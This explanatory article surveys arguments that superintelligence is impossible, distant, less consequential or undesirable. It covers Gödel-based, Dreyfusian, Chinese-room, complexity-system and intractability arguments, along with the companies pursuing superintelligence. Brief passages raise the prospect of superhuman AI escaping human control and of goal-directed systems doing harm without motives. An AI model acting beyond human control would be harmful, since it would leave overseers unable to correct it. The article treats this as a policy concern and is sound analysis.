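# Arguments that superintelligence is unlikely or the wrong goal

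## What superintelligence is, who expects it and who is building it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. As of December 2026, no company has announced such a system, but several of the best-funded technology companies are trying to build one, and some of their leaders expect it within ten years. Some critics think nobody can build a superintelligence. Others expect it only in the distant future, or think it would change the world less than its backers predict. Others oppose building it even if it is feasible.

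### The basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is any computer system that does work for which people would need intelligence, from recognising a face to proving a theorem. A system can be very good at one such task and useless at the rest, as chess programs are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, but definitions differ. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two political scientists at Georgetown University, uses the term loosely for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Euronews (2026) described it as technology that would surpass human intelligence, which is closer to superintelligence. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), OpenAI presented its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 as the beginning of the "AGI era", a claim that nobody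 can judge without first choosing a definition.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

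The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The definition requires breadth, so a program that beats everyone at Go does not qualify. A system can meet the definition however it works and whether or not it is conscious.

Recursive self-improvement is the loop in Good's argument, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, accelerating growth in capability that this loop might cause. The loop does not guarantee an explosion, because each round could bring a smaller gain than the one before. The singularity hypothesis is the stronger claim that the growth will be fast and sustained enough to break with all earlier human history.

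Good is best known for writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He added a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The longer extract on Bookmate includes this condition, but some collections of his sayings, such as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, leave it out. Researchers now call the work of meeting it alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Sam Altman asked for more in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he wrote in June 2025 as OpenAI's chief executive. He wanted a robust guarantee that AI systems will pursue what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure was the social media feed, which serves a user's short-term preferences so well that it defeats the long-term ones.

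### Who expects it

Forecasts of runaway progress predate computers. Fisher and Severini trace them to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration. Adams later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, a forecast that the website Boys Who Cried AI lists as a miss. Such misses are good evidence that people time these events badly, but much weaker evidence that the events will never happen.

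In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, named three forces that he expected to carry humanity past its present limits: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition to get there first. The best-known dates come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Kurzweil accepted that any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he argued that a steeper successor takes over each time, which keeps the overall trend exponential. He extended this "law" back to the Big Bang. Bostrom made a weaker claim in 2009, when he said the outcome depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain.

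People in the industry expect superintelligence sooner. The Decoder reported that Altman, marking OpenAI's tenth anniversary, predicted that the company would likely build it within another ten years. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), describes a "superintelligence perspective" common among people who work on AI and AI safety. They think that AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans. They also expect those systems to transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. Williams notes that AI pioneers and forecasters with impressive records take this outlook seriously too, so commercial interest cannot fully explain it.

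### The case in five premises

Writers who expect superintelligence rarely lay out their reasoning in full. Most of them rely on some version of these five premises:

1. Minds are physical. Thinking is something that brains do, and brains obey the same natural laws as everything else.
2. Machines can do what minds do. If physical processes in a brain produce human abilities, then physical processes in a computer can produce them too. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, put the conclusion flatly in a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day*, picked out: one day AI "will do all the things that we can do".
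3. Nothing stops progress at the human level. Evolution had to fit the brain into a skull and run it on about twenty watts. Engineers face neither limit, so the best human performance is an unlikely place for a ceiling.
4. AI will speed up AI research. Better systems will help to make better systems.
5. The result will be powerful. A system far better than people at science, engineering and strategy would change the world greatly, for good or ill.

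Premises 1 to 3 concern what is possible, premise 4 concerns pace, and premise 5 concerns consequences. The links between them are weaker than they look. Someone can accept premise 1, that thought is physical, and still deny premise 2 by holding that thought depends on living tissue, or on a body, in a way that no computer reproduces. Premise 3 rules out a barrier at exactly the human level but does not establish how much room lies above it. Altman concedes this: "We do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go".

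Premise 4 has changed since 1965. In Good's version the explosion starts with an ultraintelligent machine, whereas in the version Williams describes, the loop starts when AI does most of the work of AI development, and superintelligence comes at the end. The newer version can start with less capable AI, and there is already evidence for it. In 2025 Altman could point only to researchers using AI tools, which he described as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Williams reports that by November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR had judged that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. This evidence supports a speed-up, but an explosion would also require the speed-up to keep compounding.

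Good also assumed that designers would first have to learn more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons store memory and meaning. Engineers built today's systems largely without such a theory. They relied on scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Good was therefore wrong about the method as well as the date, though neither error refutes any of the five premises.

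Fisher and Severini argue that the whole dispute depends on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what time frame technological predictions should use, and how technology develops over the long run. They consider these questions more philosophical and historical than technical. That was a fair description in January 2025, but it fits premises 1 and 2 better than premise 4, on which evaluators now have measurements.

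### The organisations that have made it their aim

The first organization to pursue superintelligence was a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with the donors Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about a self-improving AI, but he soon concluded that such a system would be dangerous unless its makers solved alignment first. Critics questioned the institute's competence as well as its premises. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

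*Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) gave OpenAI's formal mission in March 2026 as "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Altman had set a higher aim in his 2025 essay, writing that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". Euronews read his new statement of principles in April 2026 as a retreat, because AGI, the focus of the 2018 charter, was now just one part of a wider rollout of AI. But OpenAI still aims at superintelligence, with limits on its capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and proposed "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026),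 they want AI labs to agree on those limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

Sutskever left OpenAI and in June 2024 co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has the narrowest aim of any company in the field: "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its founders promised to protect the research from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in the company, which expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). According to ifeng's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the deal, the company's website still listed safe superintelligence as its only goal, and the company had earned no revenue. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026)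 suggested that a first product might be close. Releasing that model would depart from the original plan unless it is a superintelligence.

Meta joined the companies trying to build superintelligence in June 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs. "Developing superintelligence is coming into sight", he wrote in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. Within a month he published a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he promised a superintelligence for each person and said that rivals wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he still wanted a superintelligence for each person and added an argument about alignment. He said that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, and that safety has to come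 from spreading the technology so widely that people check one another.

Zuckerberg's examples are modest compared with his language. One is an agent that plans baking recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) had already described Meta's effort as an extension of its product business, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence as the companies for which AGI and superintelligence were the central mission. Bostrom and Meta now use the same word, but an objection to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it may not apply to what Meta advertises, and vice versa.

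### Four kinds of objection

Critics of this project make four different claims, and each has its own relation to the premises.

| Objection | Premises it denies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build it | 1, 2 or 3 | AI doing what the critic said no machine could do |
| It will not come soon | 4, or the assumption that present methods will keep working | Sustained fast progress, with AI doing more of the research |
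| It would matter less than claimed | 5 | Large, quick effects on science, the economy or the balance of power |
| Nobody should build it | None | Good reasons to expect that people would keep control and that the benefits would outweigh the harms |

The reasons for one of these claims are seldom reasons for another. The one logical link is that if nobody can ever build a superintelligence, it will not come soon, but it could also be possible and still not come soon. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Brian Jackson of the research firm Info-Tech does not think the singularity is upon us quite yet, which is a view about timing and does not imply that superintelligence is impossible. A critic may also expect superintelligence within five years and still think that laws, habits and slow-moving institutions will blunt its effects.

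The objection that nobody should build superintelligence differs most from the others because it is a judgement about what people ought to do. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, made it in response to Zuckerberg's essay, asking how Meta or anyone else "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wants governments to bring about a pause on advanced AI and steer development toward controllable tools. His worry makes little sense unless superintelligence is feasible, fairly near and very powerful, so he has to reject the other three objections, at least as settled facts. A breakthrough such as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 counts against critics who thought machines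 incapable of deep mathematics, and it gives Aguirre more reason for urgency.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can also oppose trying to build it, on the grounds that the attempt wastes money and talent. Altman largely rejects all four objections.

### Direction, speed and scale

Williams divides the disagreement differently. He observes that each of the three claims in the superintelligence perspective combines a view about the direction AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. A critic could agree, for example, that AI will take over more and more of AI research, but doubt that it will take over most of it within a few years or that progress will then speed up dramatically.

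Williams calls this position "responsible AI scepticism" and broadly shares it. Responsible skeptics admit what current systems can do. They do not confidently predict that deep learning, the method behind those systems, is about to stall, or assume that human abilities rest on mysterious mechanisms no machine could copy. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among them. One of their general reasons for skepticism is that the largest and fastest transformation in human history has a low prior probability of happening in the next few years, so the claim that it will needs extraordinary evidence.

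He knows of no conclusive argument for this skepticism, so he thinks responsible skeptics must allow that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. In his view, even the best skeptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than the believers expect. If he is right, superintelligence may arrive later, perhaps by decades, but skeptics still have to decide whether anyone should build it.

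Williams reaches this result partly by definition, because his account of responsible skepticism excludes critics who deny premise 2 and say that no machine could match human thought. These critics dispute the direction itself. Their arguments are older than the AI industry and need an answer on their merits.

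## Arguments that machines cannot match human thought

A machine could match human thought in performance alone, or in understanding as well. Superintelligence as Bostrom defined it requires only the performance, so an argument that machines cannot understand does not rule it out unless the performance depends on understanding. Several of the best-known arguments against premise 2, that machines can do what minds do, do not clearly separate performance from understanding.

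### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a machine could check any proof in them. For any formal system F that covers ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never yields both a statement and its negation, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F contained a proof of G, it would also contain a proof of G's negation, and F would be inconsistent. F therefore contains no proof of G, which means that G is true.

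The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used this theorem in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) to argue that people are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it runs:

1. Whatever mathematics a computer can prove, it proves by following a program, and that program is equivalent to some formal system F.
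2. If F is consistent, the computer cannot prove F's sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the computer cannot. The same reasoning works for every computer, so no computer is equivalent to the mathematician.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out the problem with step 3 in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and a computer running F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. It is reasonable to believe this of the standard axioms of arithmetic. But Lucas needs an F that contains all the mathematical reasoning the mathematician is capable of, so she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent. People are not good at judging whether their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, for example, trusted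 the logical axioms on which he had built arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

Gödel's second theorem further weakens Lucas's argument, because it shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. A mathematician who was a machine would be unable to prove that her reasoning never goes wrong, and real mathematicians can't prove this about their own reasoning either.

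Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are slips, which people correct when they notice them. That may be true, but software can also check and correct its work. Alan Turing had already observed in 1947 that Gödel's theorem limits machines that never make mistakes, and that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to be infallible. Penrose made a different argument in 1994. He assumed that mathematicians know their own methods to be sound (to lead only to truths), added the hypothesis that he was equivalent to some F, derived a contradiction and rejected the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the assumption of known soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not anyone is a machine.

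Unlike some later arguments, this one concerns performance. If it worked, people could do something that no computer can, but the gap would be narrow. The sentence G for a large program is an enormous statement about numbers that nobody has any other reason to prove, and a second computer with one more axiom can prove it. A system could fail on such sentences and still far outperform people in engineering, medicine and most of mathematics. AI proofs of famous theorems do not refute Lucas, because he never denied that machines could prove ordinary theorems.

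Penrose's argument also would not rule out every possible machine. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that human cognition may be computational in some sense, but not in the sense that covers today's computers. Penrose suspects that the brain uses physics that no ordinary computer can simulate. If he is right, engineers might one day build machines that use it too.

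### Skill without rules

In the 1960s, most AI researchers wrote programs that stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill does not work this way. An experienced driver sees what a situation calls for without reciting rules as a learner does. Programmers could not write down the expert's missing rules either, because applying a rule takes judgement about whether it fits the case, and any further rule for making that judgement would need judgement too. Dreyfus inferred that computers, because they can only follow explicit rules, would fall short of people at any task that could not be isolated from the rest of life.

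Relevance was his hardest case. A person who hears that a friend has moved house revises a few beliefs and leaves thousands of others alone without going through them. A program working from a list of facts has to work out which ones the news affects. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a similar difficulty, the frame problem, to argue that thought may be beyond efficient computation. Guerzhoy points out that nobody claims people always solve the frame problem exactly. A machine that was roughly right about relevance most of the time might do as well as they do.

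Learned neural networks undercut the premise that computers can act only on rules somebody has written. To build a network that recognises faces, engineers show it many examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, without anyone writing rules for recognising a face. The network still runs on rules of arithmetic, but Dreyfus's objection was to rules about the world, such as "if the light is red, stop". He accepted that a computer might simulate the physical processes of a brain. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, treated neural networks as a serious alternative to the approach they had criticised.

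Dreyfus still had one objection to neural networks. A network has to generalise from its examples, and any set of examples is compatible with many generalisations. People pick the ones that matter to creatures with human bodies, needs and upbringings. Dreyfus expected a network without these to generalise in ways people find bizarre. Researchers have found such behaviour, for instance in image classifiers that mistake a school bus for an ostrich after changes to the picture that no person can see. However, text written by people contains a lot of information about what people find relevant, and Dreyfus did not foresee how much of it a network could absorb.

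Dreyfus's argument is about what machines can do, so their performance can count against it, as it did early on in chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using explicit rules and enormous search rather than anything like the intuition Dreyfus described. He may well have been right about how grandmasters think, but a machine did not have to think the same way to beat one. The part of his argument that survives concerns open, physical and social situations, where the question is how much a system can learn from the available data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of skeptical arguments come down to this question, including several that at first seem to be about what computers can represent at all.

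### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes and follows the instructions to pass out other symbols. The rule book is so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

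He later put the argument in three premises. The first is that programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols by shape. The second is that minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things. The third is that operating on symbols by shape is not enough to give them content. He concluded that running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Most critics attack the third premise. Their most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that he became the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. But critics can say that two sets of abilities would then share one brain, and that the man's English-speaking self would have no access to the Chinese-speaking one. The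 thought experiment also relies on the image of someone shuffling cards. A rule book that could carry on any conversation would be unimaginably large, and people's intuitions about what such a system could understand are poor evidence.

Assessing superintelligence does not require settling any of this, because Searle's thought experiment assumes that the answers leaving the room are as good as a native speaker's. Searle did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools that simulate thought. He held that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the right causal powers could think.

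Reviewing Bostrom's book in 2014, Searle argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, so people need not fear that a superintelligent one will set out to destroy them. The inference is weak, because a system that chooses actions by how well they serve some goal could do harm without having motives in Searle's sense. A chess program, for example, does not want to win in any sense Searle would accept, but it still picks moves that beat its opponent.

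In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a claim that is easier to test. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two stranded islanders. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks one of the islanders, who asks for help, the octopus cannot give a useful reply because it has no experience of bears or sticks. Guerzhoy finds two arguments in their paper. One is that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning even in principle, which succeeds or fails for much the same reasons as Searle's argument. The other is that such a system will not learn enough about the world to perform well. Whether that is true depends on the training data and the model.

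### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur trained in medicine, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough for the model to run on a computer and do what the system does.

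Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts and the ways they interact change, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings and on everything that has happened before. A clock is only complicated, because its parts and their interactions stay the same. A complex system need never settle into a stable pattern, so no record of its past behaviour is a fair sample of its future behaviour. They think this defeats machine learning as well as hand-written equations, because learning from data assumes that new cases will resemble the old ones. Conversation is one of their main examples, because either speaker can change the subject, the purpose or the meaning of a word at any moment.

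One can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. Meteorologists cannot model the atmosphere exactly, and growing errors make their forecasts useless after a couple of weeks, but they can still forecast tomorrow's weather well. How good a model needs to be depends on the job. To match a person at a job, a system only has to do as well as the person, who also works with rough models and past experience.

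The larger gap is that the conclusion follows only if building a system as capable as a human requires a model of the human. Landgrebe and Smith think it does, because the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence and they see no other specification to build from. But aircraft designers did not need a mathematical model of a bird. The best Go programs learned by playing against themselves, with no model of a Go player's brain, and evolution produced human intelligence without any model at all.

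Their argument has been tested most directly on language, which they predicted machines would not master. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at once. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, as the person 73% of the time. Fooling a stranger for five minutes does not show that a program can follow a long negotiation, but a system with no model of the brain still did something that a strict reading of the argument ruled out.

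The argument better supports a limit on how much a superintelligence could achieve (premise 5). People, markets and governments are complex systems, and a superintelligence would have to predict them in order to steer them. If small unknowns quickly grow into large ones, extra intelligence adds only a little foresight. The resulting limit could still be well above human performance.

### The intractability theorem

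Landgrebe and Smith leave their central mathematical claim informal, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, and so accept that human-like AI is possible in principle. They deny that engineers can produce it by machine learning in practice, and apply this claim to AI built in the next few decades or so. Two of them went further in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, where Iris van Rooij called the goal "a fool's errand" and Olivia Guest predicted that natural resources would run out long before anyone came close.

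The theorem depends on the idea of an intractable problem. A problem is intractable if no algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a human. She can draw samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something a human might do in it. The problem they call AI-by-Learning is then:

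- **Given:** a number K and a way of sampling from D.
- **Task:** find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A which, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those a human might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of the situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and a human might show four of them, guessing succeeds about 0.4% of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. "Slightly" means that δ and ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

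Ingenia's task is simplified in other ways too. Her data contain no errors or bias, she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and she knows that a suitable algorithm exists. The argument is that if even this simplified problem is intractable, the real one must be harder.

The proof is a reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a size limit k. One of two things is certain to be true. Either some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which. The reduction goes as follows:

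1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Call each x a "situation" and each y a "behaviour", set K = k, and run M on the samples.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat many times (but only polynomially many) and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

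If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly find a program that does better than chance within that many attempts. If none exists, no program of the permitted size does better than chance, so M cannot find one. Either way the answer is very probably right, so M would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. But *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) contains a theorem which implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard. On this argument, M cannot exist.

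### Which unproved assumption the theorem needs

The intractability result that van Rooij and colleagues say they "formally prove" is conditional. Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. If P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP is also quick to solve, then NP-hardness is no obstacle. Because Hirahara's reduction and the learning method both use random choices, the theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP (written NP ⊄ BPP). Most specialists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

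In October 2026 an AI at OpenAI refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic puzzle, takes a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. Its refutation does not affect the theorem. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be slower than polynomial. For example, an algorithm that takes 2 to the power √n steps would need about 10³⁰ steps at n = 10,000. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and Hirahara mentions the Exponential Time Hypothesis only when discussing other people's results.

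The refutation does weaken the authors' description of their result. They write that AI trained this way will be wrong in "exponentially many situations" and that scaling up will consume astronomical resources. NP-hardness alone never guaranteed exponential growth, and researchers who wanted such a guarantee often assumed the hypothesis that has now been refuted.

### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

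A more damaging criticism, made by Guerzhoy (2024) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that the letter D changes meaning during the proof. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 of the reduction it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on those other distributions, in which case the reduction would fail. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method learns *every* distribution in a very broad class, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s.

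Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if valid, would also prove that learning to label the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, is intractable. The proof uses no fact about humans, so every step stays the same when "the labels in ImageNet" replaces "human behaviour". Yet neural networks have classified ImageNet pictures well since 2012. The same substitution would make it intractable to learn whether a picture is darker or lighter than average grey. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that general type are hard, when some have a structure that makes them easy.

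Human behaviour has plenty of structure. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules, and the scenes they react to are made of objects with edges and surfaces. Learning methods succeed when their built-in preferences, or inductive biases, suit the structure of the data, as image networks' biases suit photographs. Guerzhoy argues that the theorem is not evidence against the existence of a method with the right biases for human behaviour, though he does not claim to know that one exists.

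The paper contains a partial answer, which van Rooij has also hinted at on social media. The proof covers only distributions that an efficient program could sample from, and human behaviour is among them if thinking is efficient computation. This class is still too broad. It includes, for example, the outputs of cryptographic functions designed to look random, and nobody has shown that everyday human behaviour resembles those. One could reply that people can compute such functions by hand, but they usually use pencil and paper, and a learner that saw the intermediate steps or had read the textbook would find the task much easier.

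Hirahara's hard cases are also unusual in that the standard method for solving simultaneous equations easily finds *some* rule that fits the data. The difficult part is deciding whether a program below the size limit, K, can express such a rule. The theorem therefore depends on K, but a company training a model does not need the shortest program that works. Assuming that secure cryptography exists could fix this, since it makes some rules unlearnable for any efficient method, whatever the size of its output. It would still be necessary to show that human behaviour contains such rules.

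Theorems of this kind are also hard to apply to actual machines. Intractability describes how the work grows as n increases without limit, but people deal with situations of limited length. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that real situations are complex enough for this growth to matter, but the theorem doesn't give the value of n at which it starts to matter. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* dismisses complexity theory as a source of practical limits on AI, partly because the field's results mostly concern deterministic algorithms. That objection doesn't apply to this theorem, which covers randomised methods and very rough approximations. The post's objection that the results concern fully general solutions is stronger, because people get a lot out of less general methods in practice. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and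 other advances have brought most of the benefits expected from P = NP without breaking encryption.

Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their minds. They hold that apparent counterexamples are "decoys", systems that look human-like in loose tests but fail strict ones. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, which announces their 2026 paper, van Rooij repeats that AI systems can never be trained to human level and "won't even be able to get close". Their paper relies on the 2024 theorem without addressing the objection about human data. The decoy argument has some value as advice to psychologists, who should not assume that a program that gives human answers arrives at them in a human way. As a defence of the theorem it is circular, because it relies on the theorem to predict that every impressive system will fail a strict enough test.

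Guerzhoy has also raised a problem for anyone who thinks that minds are physical and that no feasible process can produce one. A physical process on Earth produced human minds. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially improbable happened here. This does not refute the theorem, since evolution did not learn by sampling human behaviour. But it is evidence against the broader claim that human-level AI is impossible, and it suggests that engineers could try methods other than imitation if the theorem proved to be an obstacle.

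Chess and Go programs trained by self-play already learn without human examples, and developers now train language models partly by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. AI-by-Learning, however, counts an output as a success only if it belongs to Bₛ, the set of things a person might do in that situation. A program would therefore score zero if it always found a better move, diagnosis or proof than any person would.

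## Arguments that intelligence is not a quantity to be raised without limit

Chess has a rule for deciding who has won, so anyone can check that a program plays better than the world champion. There is no such rule for intelligence as a whole, and some critics conclude that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. On their view, premise 3, that nothing stops progress at the human level, depends on a scale that nobody has found, on which human intelligence is a particular level.

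### Kelly's five counterclaims

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that belief in a coming superhuman AI depends on five assumptions that had no evidence to support them, and he offered a counterclaim to each.

| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
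| Engineers will build a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI will not be either |
| Silicon can reproduce human intelligence | Cost will limit how closely other materials can imitate human thought |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Progress needs other things besides intelligence |

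Kelly supports the first counterclaim with animals. If intelligence were one quantity, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by it, and they can't. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns better than any person could, though it does worse at most other tasks. Kelly compares the ranking of minds to the old "ladder" of evolution, which biologists gave up because every living species has been evolving for the same length of time. He expects engineers to invent many new kinds of thinking, some far beyond people in some respects, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

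That comparison fit the AI of 2017, when a Go program could only play Go, much better than it fits a language model that translates, writes software and proves theorems. It also leaves superintelligence possible. If machines as a group can beat people at every mental task, someone could put the whole group under one controlling program, and the result would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which does not depend on how a system works inside.

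The philosopher Tim Crane reaches Kelly's conclusion from the meaning of the word "intelligent". He told Arnold (2026), in the interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that it is an evaluative term, like "moral" or "rational". Calling people's thinking intelligent means judging how well they think in a given context. Someone who reasons poorly in mathematics may have a sharp sense of how other people feel, which is also a kind of intelligence. IQ tests cover a narrow range of abilities, and in Crane's view calling that range "intelligence" is only a stipulation. He infers that no single scale ranks people, machines and animals, and that there is therefore no such thing as superintelligence or the singularity.

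Crane may well be right that "intelligence" is an evaluative word, but he infers too much from this. "Good cook" is evaluative too, and nobody thinks cooking ability is a natural quantity like mass, yet a chef who makes every dish better than a beginner does is still the better cook.

### Superiority without a scale

Suppose that three agents attempt the same three tasks, with these results:

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
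|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in translating a page | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Faults found in 100 broken engines | 70 | 90 | 60 |
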